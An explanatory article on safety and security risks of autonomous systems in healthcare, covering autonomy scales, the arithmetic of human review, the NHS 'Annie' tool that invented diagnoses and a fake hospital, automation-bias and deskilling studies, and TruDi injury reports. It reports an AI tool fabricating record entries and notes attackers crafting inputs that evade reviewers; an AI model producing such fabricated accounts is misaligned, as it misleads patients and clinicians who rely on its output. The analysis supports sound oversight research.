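# Risks of autonomous systems in healthcare and critical infrastructure, by level of autonomy

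## What autonomy means and how supervision limits harm

An autonomous system selects or carries out actions without a person deciding each one. Some are older devices that don't need artificial intelligence (AI), such as cardiac pacemakers and the relays that disconnect a power line when they detect a fault. Others are newer, such as cars that drive with nobody at the wheel, software that renews prescriptions, and AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that plan steps and use tools to reach a goal. Hospitals, roads and electricity grids now depend on both old and new systems, and a wrong action in any of these places can injure people or cut off something they need.

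The resulting risks are of two kinds, safety and security. Safety risk is the chance of harm from error, malfunction or misuse without hostile intent. For example, a glucose sensor might drift and cause an insulin pump to deliver too much insulin. Security risk is the chance of harm from a person or software gaining access or influence they should not have. An intruder can cause the same overdose by feeding the pump false glucose readings, but records of how often sensors drift don't help predict how often such attacks will happen.

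More autonomy can raise or lower risk, depending on which part of the work the machine has taken over and who can still catch its mistakes. In *Medical robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) expect the risk that a malfunction harms a patient to rise as people oversee less and robots perceive, decide and act more. But the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, lists a lower overall level of risk among the reasons for giving medical equipment more autonomy. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2017) also notes that the aviation industry often added automation as a safety measure, and that in numerous cases the added automation was a major contributor to a fatal accident.

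### The four parts of a task

The same IEC technical report, IEC/TR 60601-4-1, describes the division of work by splitting a task into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it, and monitoring the situation and the result.

Managing a patient's high blood pressure involves four functions. Someone or something has to identify the treatment options (raise the dose, add a second drug, or change nothing), choose one, carry it out by instructing the patient or the pharmacy, and check later readings to see whether it worked. A doctor can do all four, or a program can do any one of them while the doctor does the rest. Since each function can belong to a person or a machine, there are sixteen ways to divide the work, not counting those in which the two share a function.

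External defibrillators, one of the six worked examples in the IEC report, show how small the difference between two levels of autonomy can be. With a manual defibrillator, a clinician reads the heart rhythm, decides on a shock and delivers it. A semi-automatic model analyses the rhythm and determines whether a shock is appropriate, but a bystander has to press the button. A fully automatic model differs only in delivering the shock itself, but this means the bystander can no longer withhold it when somebody is still touching the patient.

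The level of autonomy is how much of the sensing, deciding, acting and checking the system does rather than a person. IEC offers manufacturers three methods for determining it: a description in words, a binary classification, and a weighted method that treats the four functions separately. It also recommends care with the word "autonomous", because in ordinary speech it means a high degree of autonomy and nobody has specified what counts as high.

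### Scales of autonomy

Most writers combine the four functions into a single number. For surgical robots, the usual scale is that of Yang and colleagues, which runs from 0 to 5. A Level 0 robot follows the surgeon's commands, perhaps scaling down hand movements. A Level 1 robot gives mechanical guidance, for example by resisting when an instrument strays towards a forbidden region, while the surgeon keeps continuous control. At Level 2 the surgeon has discrete control, for example indicating where a row of stitches should go and then watching the robot sew it. A Level 3 robot generates strategies and relies on the surgeon to choose or approve one. A Level 4 robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision, much as a trainee operates under a senior surgeon. A Level 5 robot performs an entire operation with no human needed, which the 2017 proposal described as science fiction.

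In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) restated the levels in terms of the four functions for their review of robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They rated most of the robots at Level 1.

| Level | Generates options | Selects | Executes | Monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon |
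| 1, robot assistance | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, with the robot's aid | Surgeon, with the robot's aid |
| 2, task autonomy | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot | Robot |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Robot | Surgeon | Robot | Robot |
| 4, high autonomy | Robot | Robot, if the surgeon approves | Robot | Robot |
| 5, full autonomy | Robot | Robot | Robot | Robot |

The surgeon may watch at any level, even where the last column lists "robot". Levels 3 and 4 differ only slightly. At Level 3 the robot proposes plans and the surgeon picks or revises one, while at Level 4 the robot picks the plan and the surgeon approves it.

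The surgical scale is modeled on the driving scale from SAE International, an engineering society, which also runs from 0 to 5. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, while the driver supervises throughout. At Level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, but the person must take over on request. A Level 4 car doesn't need a person to take over within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and other conditions it was designed for. A Level 5 car can drive itself without being limited to such a domain.

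Two ideas from this scheme, operating conditions and the fallback, apply to every other field. Operating conditions are the patients, places, inputs and circumstances a system was designed and tested for. The fallback is what the system does, or who takes over, when it cannot continue safely. In driving, the fallback passes from the person to the car between Levels 3 and 4, so a Level 4 car must be able to handle trouble itself, for example by pulling over.

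In 2020 Danielle Bitterman and colleagues adapted the driving scheme to medical AI, which regulators and developers had typically classified as either assistive or autonomous. Their proposal has five levels, which *When Doctors and AI Interact* lists as data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. They tied the levels to the factors that make an autonomous program risky. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* restates these factors as who monitors medical events and responds to them, whether a backup decision-maker is available, and in what context the program runs.

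A higher level on such a scale seems to move responsibility from the doctor to the designer. *When Doctors and AI Interact* objects to this, arguing that autonomy is hard to define in medicine when the algorithms depend so heavily on the many people who contributed to their instructions. This is a fair point about blame, but it is a much weaker objection to using the scale to describe who does what at the bedside, which is the use that matters for counting errors.

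*Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) compares driving and drug dosing on a shorter scale, from 0 to 4. At Level 1 the AI gives advice, like a satellite navigation device that the driver may ignore. At Level 2 the AI changes the doses while doctors check continually, as a driver keeps both hands on the wheel of a car that holds its lane. At Level 3 doctors no longer check continually, but one remains available as backup. Level 4 has no backup, and Festor and colleagues question whether anyone would ever want it in healthcare.

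At Level 3, unlike Level 2, nobody watches the system all the time, so it has to detect when its output might be wrong and raise an alert. A dosing program that is accurate on average but gives no warning when its output is uncertain would be dangerous at Level 3, though it would be tolerable at Level 2.

### Why one number can mislead

A robot's level of autonomy depends partly on who assigns it. Yang and colleagues put remotely operated robots at Level 0, while Lee and colleagues put them at Level 1. Some robots mill bone for a joint implant after the surgeon has approved the plan. The review by Lee and colleagues puts these at Level 3, but Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, call the same kind of milling a Level 4 action. The level can also change from one run to the next. *In vitro development of the Autonomous Colonoscope Robot System (ACRS)* describes a robot that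 steers a colonoscope through a training model. The investigators scored a trial as Level 4 when the robot finished alone and as Level 3 when a person had to help it past a difficult spot.

There is disagreement about Level 5, the top of the scale. Gumbs and colleagues observe that a pacemaker senses, decides and acts on a patient for years with no clinician involved, and they effectively place it at Level 5 without using the label. Level 5 can therefore reasonably be described either as science fiction or as a device that cardiologists have long implanted routinely, because the number combines how independently a system works with how much it takes on. A pacemaker does a very small job, and a robotic surgeon would need the same independence to do an enormous one.

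The first limitation of an autonomy level is therefore that it doesn't show scope. In *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, Nagy and Haidegger (2022) address this by using three scales where others use one: the robot's autonomy, the complexity of its surroundings (from a rigid training board to living tissue that moves and changes shape), and the complexity of the task (from moving pegs on a board to stopping an acute bleed). A robot that transfers pegs unaided and one that stops bleeding unaided could have the same autonomy level but differ by four points on each of the other scales.

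Speed also affects how well people can supervise a system that acts alone. A program that adjusts a drug every few weeks leaves them time to object, but a relay that opens a circuit breaker in a fraction of a second does not.

Whether an action can be reversed matters just as much. Shujaat (2026), in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, compares software that plans a series of tooth-straightening aligners with a robot that cuts jawbone for an implant. Their risks differ greatly even at the same level of autonomy, because a dentist can revise the aligners but cannot put bone back. Shujaat concludes that each function of a device should have its own autonomy level, and that the device as a whole should not have one.

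Systems at the same level of autonomy can differ considerably, even within one field. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* reports that some Level 2 dental implant robots start work only after the surgeon has placed the arm inside the mouth, while others navigate to the surgical site on their own.

Finally, permissions are what a system is technically able to read, change or set in motion. They matter most for software, where terms are even less settled. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no accepted definition of an AI agent. People use the word for a program that calls a tool, one that pursues an objective over many steps, and one that adapts its behaviour over time. Suppose two agents work through a patient's record with equal independence. One can only read the record and draft a letter, while the other can also send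 prescriptions to a pharmacy. The scales would rate them as equally autonomous, but a mistake by the second can result in someone receiving the wrong drug. In a power company or a waterworks, the permissions to worry about are those over operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers.

Permissions also largely determine the security risk. An intruder who corrupts an advisory program still has to get the bad advice past a person, while one who takes control of a program that acts by itself can do whatever the program is permitted to do. Autonomous systems also tend to have more connections, because they must be linked to sensors and actuators. Gumbs and colleagues say that an operating room that learns from its own data is inherently exposed.

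The scales are still useful for showing when a person's role changes, such as when they stop approving actions and start watching the system act. But they are poor measures of danger, as several of their own users concede. Lee and colleagues write that risk ultimately depends on the procedure. Festor and colleagues point out that an AI that mows a lawn badly has very different consequences from one that fails to keep a car in its lane on a motorway.

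*Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the single autonomy label with a report on four things: what the robot can sense, plan or execute; what the AI can recommend; how far the work proceeds without human input; and who sets the goals, approves risky actions, overrides the system and remains accountable. Risk would be judged separately, from factors including how invasive and urgent the task is and whether a person could take over in time. The FDA has similarly proposed grading medical AI by harm as well as autonomy.

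### In the loop and on the loop

Supervision comes in two main forms. A human in the loop must approve each action before it takes effect, while a human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene.

The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), an American non-profit that assesses health technology, published a scale for blood-pressure prescribing that shows where supervision shifts from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. At Level 1, a device displays the readings and the clinician decides what to do. At Level 2, the AI recommends a change of medication and the clinician must approve it, so there is a human in the loop. At Level 3, the AI tells the patient to change the dose, following an approved algorithm, and clinicians step in only if a reading crosses a safety threshold, so the human is on the loop and fairly removed from individual dosing decisions. At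 Level 4, the AI starts and adjusts prescriptions without clinician oversight.

A single system can combine human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop supervision. A surgeon working with a Level 3 robot must approve the plan before the robot acts, then monitors the cutting and can intervene.

The two forms also fail in different ways. With a person in the loop, the system waits for a decision, though the person may make it carelessly. A person on the loop has to notice a problem, understand it and act before it causes harm, while the system keeps running. Festor and colleagues therefore require any delay in the human response to be short enough for the application. Nagy and Haidegger similarly require surgical robots at Level 3 and above to react quickly to unexpected events, either by dealing with them or by handing over to the surgeon. When the system acts within milliseconds, a person on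 the loop can only deal with the consequences.

### The arithmetic of supervision

How much harm does supervision prevent? A simple formula gives a first answer. Call the share of a system's errors that a reviewer stops before they take effect the catch rate. Then:

**errors that take effect = decisions × error rate × (1 − catch rate)**

If the reviewer sees only a random sample of the decisions, the share of all errors caught is the catch rate multiplied by the share of decisions reviewed. The following numbers are invented. A system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 2% of them (200) wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors in the decisions they review. The last row adds a more accurate, unsupervised system with an error rate of 0.3%.

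| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Errors made | Errors stopped | Errors that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% error rate, review of every decision | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| 2% error rate, review of a random 10% before release | 200 | 16 | 184 |
| 2% error rate, no review | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 0.3% error rate, no review | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The unsupervised system in the last row lets fewer errors through than the fully supervised one in the first, which shows how autonomy can sometimes lower risk, as IEC says. When a reviewer checks every output and catches 80% of errors, a 2% error rate falls to an effective 0.4%, so any unsupervised system with an error rate below 0.4% lets fewer errors through. For the supervised system to do better than the one in the last row, its reviewer would need to catch more than 85% of errors.

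Adding the same reviewer to the more accurate system would still help, because at the same catch rate only 6 errors would take effect. But the reviewer would read about 417 decisions for each error caught with the 0.3% system, compared with about 63 with the 2% system. Reviewing every decision therefore becomes more tedious, and more expensive per error caught, as the system improves. PHTI reports from a workshop on autonomous care that human review of each action, such as every message from a mental health chatbot, does not scale, and it suggests that benchmarks should accommodate monitoring by AI. An AI reviewer would also let some errors through, and perhaps many if it is so similar to the system it checks that it misses the same errors.

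Random review stops almost no errors, as the table shows, but it is useful for measuring how often they occur. A reviewer who normally finds about 16 errors in a sample of 1,000 and one day finds 32 can tell that something has changed.

Review stops more errors when it targets the decisions most likely to be wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the 2% system flags the tenth of its decisions about which it is least certain, and that half of its errors fall in that tenth. Reviewing only the flagged cases would stop 80 errors and leave 120, whereas the same effort spent on randomly selected cases would leave 184. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) discusses a design of this type by Leibig and colleagues. The AI reports scans on its own when it is highly confident that they are normal, and it sends the others to clinicians without showing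 them its prediction. If a clinician then misses a lesion about which the AI is confident, a warning appears. The 2025 paper supports dividing cases in this way but argues that confidence is too narrow a basis, because the clinical context should also help determine which patients a machine may handle alone.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula's most obvious omission is severity. It counts a misspelt street name and a tenfold overdose as one error each, so the unsupervised system's 30 errors could easily do more harm than the supervised system's 40. A better calculation would work out the number of errors of each kind and multiply it by the harm one such error does.

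The formula also counts only the system's errors, not the reviewer's. If the reviewer in the example wrongly overturned 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, that would add 98 errors, more than twice the number the reviewer missed. The formula also leaves out what would happen with no system at all. PHTI notes that only one in four Americans with high blood pressure has it under control, and participants in its workshop said an autonomous tool should be compared with the care patients actually receive. Some people see no doctor, and for them the tool should not be compared with an ideal doctor who sees every patient on time.

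The multiplication also assumes that the average is what matters, but errors can come in batches. A faulty update can make a system repeat the same mistake for hours, and a shared component can fail in a thousand vehicles at once. When one fault or event makes many units fail at the same time, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Suppose that all 200 errors in the example are the same error, and that a reviewer has an 80% chance of recognising the pattern and stopping every one, but otherwise takes it for normal and stops none. On average, 40 errors still get through, but there is an 80% chance that none do and a 20% chance that all 200 do. A hospital or grid operator that can deal with 40 errors may be unable to deal with 200.

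Attackers make the calculation even less reliable. An error rate of 2% applies to the inputs that the system ordinarily receives. An attacker who can choose the inputs can search for ones that make the system fail and, among those, for ones that look innocent to a reviewer. On such inputs the error rate may be close to 100% and the catch rate close to zero, whatever the tests showed. If the system has wide enough permissions, the attacker needs only one such input.

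Finally, the catch rate can fall over time. Reviewers who see a system get hundreds of cases right come to trust it and become prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Shujaat describes a corresponding problem in conditional autonomy, where the main risk is that a clinician on the loop has the power to override the machine but fails to use it when something unusual happens. Yang and colleagues expect that dexterity and basic surgical skills may also decline as robots take over the manual work. A surgeon who has lost those skills is still the fallback when the robot stops.

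In the invented example, if the reviewer's catch rate falls from 80% to 50%, the number of errors that take effect rises from 40 to 100, even though the system performs exactly as before. The number of errors caught drops from 160 to 100, which could be mistaken for an improvement in the system. To distinguish a better system from a less effective reviewer, an operator has to measure the catch rate directly, for instance by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches.

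## An invented diagnosis in an NHS patient record

In 2025 a healthy London man in his mid-twenties learned that his medical record listed diabetes and suspected heart disease. The false diagnoses came from a summary by Annie, an AI tool that handles incoming documents for general practitioners (GPs) in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Annie has very little autonomy. It drafts a summary and suggests filing codes. A member of staff must approve both before they enter the record, but this check did not stop the errors.

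### From a sore throat to an eye screening

The fullest public account is *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025), a *Fortune* report based on the patient's records and interviews with him and the NHS. The man had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. At about the same time, an entry marked as generated by Annie appeared in his record. It omitted the tonsillitis and instead listed chest pain and shortness of breath, attributed to "likely angina due to coronary artery disease". It also listed type 2 diabetes, diagnosed late the year before, with drugs and doses. It named the document's source as "Health Hospital", at 456 Care Road in Health City, with a postcode that was also invented.

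Matthew Noble, a doctor who responded for the NHS, told Nolan that the staff member reviewing the draft, a medical summariser, had spotted the mistake and started correcting it. The summariser was then distracted and saved Annie's original version instead of the corrected one.

The man later received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, a yearly check for people with diabetes. Nolan presumes the false entry triggered the invitation. The man worried briefly, then decided it must be an administrative error. He already had a routine blood test booked for the next day, and the nurse there asked about his diabetes. When he said he didn't have diabetes, they went through his notes and found the AI summaries. He then requested his full record and traced the diagnosis to Annie.

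The only reported harm was a worried evening and an unnecessary invitation to a diabetes appointment. It could have been worse if a doctor treating him in an emergency had relied on the list of drugs. He was unusually well placed to notice the error. An NHS employee told Nolan that many elderly or less literate patients might not have known anything was wrong, and someone who already had several illnesses could easily have found the invitation plausible.

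### Was it human error?

Noble called the episode a "one-off case of human error" and stressed that a person must review every document before anyone files it. Anima Health, which makes Annie, did not respond to Nolan's questions, so her report has no explanation from the company of how the tool invented a hospital.

Noble's description of the last step fits his own account, in which a person saved the wrong version. But that account also makes it hard to blame careless reading, because the summariser had noticed the error. The catch rate in the supervision formula counts errors stopped, which requires both noticing the error and filing the corrected version. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer notices 95% of errors and then files the right version 98% of the time. The catch rate is about 93%, and reading more carefully can improve only the first figure. The second depends largely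 on the software, for example on whether the uncorrected draft can still be saved once someone has begun to edit it.

A program could have automatically looked up the hospital or the postcode in a register and rejected the draft if it found neither. It could also have compared the new diagnoses with the rest of the patient's record and asked for confirmation. Nolan's report doesn't mention any such checks, and if Annie had any, they failed.

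The NHS employee argued that slips like the summariser's are fairly inevitable when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries. This explanation is more useful than human error. A person typing summaries can also save the wrong file, but that file would rarely contain a made-up hospital. Blaming human error also leads to the weakest remedy, telling staff to be more careful. Staff in a busy practice will be distracted again, whereas changing the software would protect every practice that uses it.

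The description of the error as a "one-off" deserves more doubt. It was discovered because a nurse happened to see the patient the day after his letter arrived, and neither the NHS nor Anima gave Nolan figures for how often Annie's drafts are wrong or how often staff correct them. TechTarget's *ECRI* (2026) also cites American data from the Office of Inspector General showing that about half of patient safety events and harms go unreported.

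British regulation also relied on the human check. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) listed Annie as a Class I medical device, a low-risk category that includes bandages and examination lights. According to Nolan, a clinician must review the output of AI tools in this class before it enters the record. Noble mentioned a summariser but no clinician. Brendan Delaney, a GP and professor at Imperial College London, told Nolan that several companies were rushing to get Class 2a registration, which has stricter controls and which they should already have had. Anima was among those seeking it.

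In July 2026 the MHRA published guidance on related tools that draft notes from recorded consultations. These tools fall outside the medical device rules if they only transcribe, summarise or suggest codes for a clinician to review. A tool that acts without that review is a regulated device. Leaving the reviewed tools outside the rules makes sense only if reviewers catch most of the errors.

### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

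In experiments, they often don't. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the evidence, describes the best-known one, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that they believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

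*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested a similar effect with brain scans. Nine readers looked at 20 cases with and without AI. In some cases, the AI marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as an aneurysm (a dangerous bulge). The table shows how readers performed in both experiments when the AI was wrong.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms graded correctly, with a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, without AI | With a false AI finding |
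|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but only the most experienced readers of brain scans were unaffected, and each figure for the scans rests on 30 readings. In the mammography experiment, even the most experienced readers caught fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. Sánchez warns against applying these numbers to a clinic, because the AI was simulated and was wrong far more often than a real product would be, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. But the frequent errors may also have made the readers more careful, so the catch rate in a clinic could be even lower.

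A machine can also mislead by leaving something out, as Annie did with the tonsillitis. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. The study was small and the researchers had deliberately included many errors in the test, but omissions are a serious problem for anyone reviewing a summary because there is no false sentence to notice.

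These experiments used images. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with text, which is closer to Annie's work. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. The other half received recommendations with errors deliberately inserted in three of the six cases.

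Blinded assessors gave the first group an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Use of the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by roughly 28 points. The age of the model hardly matters here, because the investigators wrote the errors themselves and were testing the doctors.

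One trial in real clinics found no sign of doctors copying an AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports on PreA, a chatbot that helped prepare patients' consultations with specialists. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of doctors who had PreA's help from those of doctors who didn't, but it did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests ordered or treatment plans. These results are reassuring about everyday use and suggest that artificial experiments may exaggerate the problem. But the doctors may have paid the chatbot little attention, and the comparison doesn't show how many of its errors they would have caught.

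### What happens when the machine is off

Automation bias affects people while they have a machine's output in front of them. Loss of skill, often called deskilling, is a decline in what a person can do without the machine. A hospital could reduce automation bias by changing how the output appears on the screen, but that would not help a doctor who can no longer manage when the system is down.

The main evidence for deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marked suspected growths on the screen and was on some days and off others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the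 three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

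This was a before-and-after comparison, though, and the AI was not the only change. After Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. Doctors might well have spent less time on each inspection because they had nearly twice as many patients.

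Another figure in the study makes deskilling less certain. On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below their earlier rate of 28.4%. If AI had only weakened their unaided performance, the AI-assisted rate should have been above the old level, because the same device had raised detection by about 20% in relative terms in an earlier randomised trial. A change in the patients or the pace of work would explain why both rates were low. Budzyń and colleagues conclude instead that AI may look good in randomised trials partly because the doctors in the comparison group have got worse, but their data don't show which explanation is right.

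A trial designed to look for lasting effects of using AI found none. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, the rates in the three phases were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. The seven inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment, their final rate did not differ significantly from their first. Some of them did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

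The Norwegian result doesn't flatly contradict the Polish one, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, suggest that any deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would make it more like a lapse in attention than a lost ability. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline even while AI was in use. The study followed a single centre for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms, and detection in the other rooms held up in an analysis of 4,712 patients.

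A lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors therefore looks unproven and, on present evidence, fairly unlikely over a few months or years. But trainees may never acquire the skill. An editorial quoted by Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, warns that AI could be a crutch that hides a trainee's deficiencies until someone takes it away.

### The case for checking with AI

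Experiments with planted errors measure what happens when the AI is wrong, but patients also benefit when it is right. In several large studies, the benefit was greater than the harm. The strongest evidence is MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial that randomised about 106,000 women. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard two readers, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group, so the extra detections were not accompanied by more missed tumours.

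Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised colonoscopy trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when using AI and 36.7% without it. Gains seem smaller in ordinary practice. Calafiore describes a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, where detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at sites that received AI devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at sites that didn't. At Zhou's hospital, a three-month trial found no improvement, and the unit stopped using the system.

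The results for language models are more mixed. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. Later trials found more benefit from giving doctors AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two of them. In one from 2025, doctors using GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In the other, by Everett and colleagues (2026), AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors with AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone in either trial.

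If the model alone outperforms a doctor using the model, the doctor must sometimes be rejecting good advice, which weakens the case for human review. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the better of the two working separately. Still, a written test leaves out much of what a doctor knows about a real patient, and none of these averages shows how serious a model's worst errors are. A reviewer who lowers the average score by a few points could be worth having if they catch occasional fabrications, such as an invented hospital.

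Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in one experiment, reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw the answers of an AI system that cites its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI's help turned 110 wrong answers into right ones and 23 right answers into wrong ones. It was beneficial overall, but if the patients had been real, those affected by the 23 new errors would have been worse off.

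Sánchez has a plausible but untested explanation for why AI helps more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can quickly inspect a spot that AI has marked on a scan, but checking a diagnosis requires much the same reasoning as making one. Annie's summaries fall somewhere in between. Checking one is not difficult, but it means reading the original letter, which is the work the tool is supposed to save.

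### What raises a catch rate

ECRI, a patient safety organisation, put AI in diagnosis at the top of its list of patient safety concerns for 2026. TechTarget reports that ECRI warned AI could increase the risk of missed, delayed and incorrect diagnoses, and said clinicians should treat it as a supplement to their own expertise. ECRI also recommends training clinicians in each system's proper use and limitations. In January, it had already named overreliance on chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as the year's biggest health technology hazard.

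Training is sensible, but there is little evidence that it helps people catch more errors. All the physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had received 20 hours of training, and wrong advice still misled them. As Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat without solving the problem.

Explanations have a worse record. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and showing them a visual explanation of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. Citations can help or hurt. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who had started with the wrong answer adopted the AI's correct one 76.9% of the time when they thought a citation supported it, and 34% of the time when they didn't. When the AI was wrong and physicians had started with the right answer,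 they kept it in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. The numbers are small and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, but a reference that looks relevant seems to persuade people whether or not the answer is correct.

The most direct evidence for an effective safeguard is a 2026 randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on the average rating of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95%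 confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The result is encouraging, but it may overstate how well the method works. The investigators had planted the errors, so three other models had a good chance of spotting them. Models may be less likely to catch mistakes that language models share. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify. This is a reason for a tool like Annie to show each diagnosis next to the sentence in the hospital letter that supports it, and to flag any diagnosis that has none. The invented diabetes would then have had no sentence beside it, provided the software copied sentences from the letter instead of letting the model write them. None of these experiments tested such a display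 on medical summaries, or measured how often reviewers find an error but then save the wrong file.

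## Surgical guidance and surgical robots

Surgical navigation systems show the position of the surgeon's instruments on a scan of the patient's head. They help surgeons working deep in the sinuses, where bone hides the carotid arteries, which supply the brain. The systems don't move the instruments, so they rank near the bottom of any scale of autonomy. But a wrong position can be hard to notice, and a surgeon who trusts it can injure the patient within a second.

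### Injury reports about the TruDi system

Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery that had been on the market for about three years. According to a Reuters investigation, the FDA had received seven unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and one of an injury before the change. Afterwards it received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events, with at least 10 people reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, TruDi allegedly gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

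Both stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph's suit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon who was widening her sinus opening with a small balloon in June 2022. Donna Fernihough's suit concerns a similar operation in May 2023 and alleges that Acclarent knew, or should have known, that the AI made the system unreliable. According to Futurism, her suit also alleges that the company aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two cases are not independent tests of the device.

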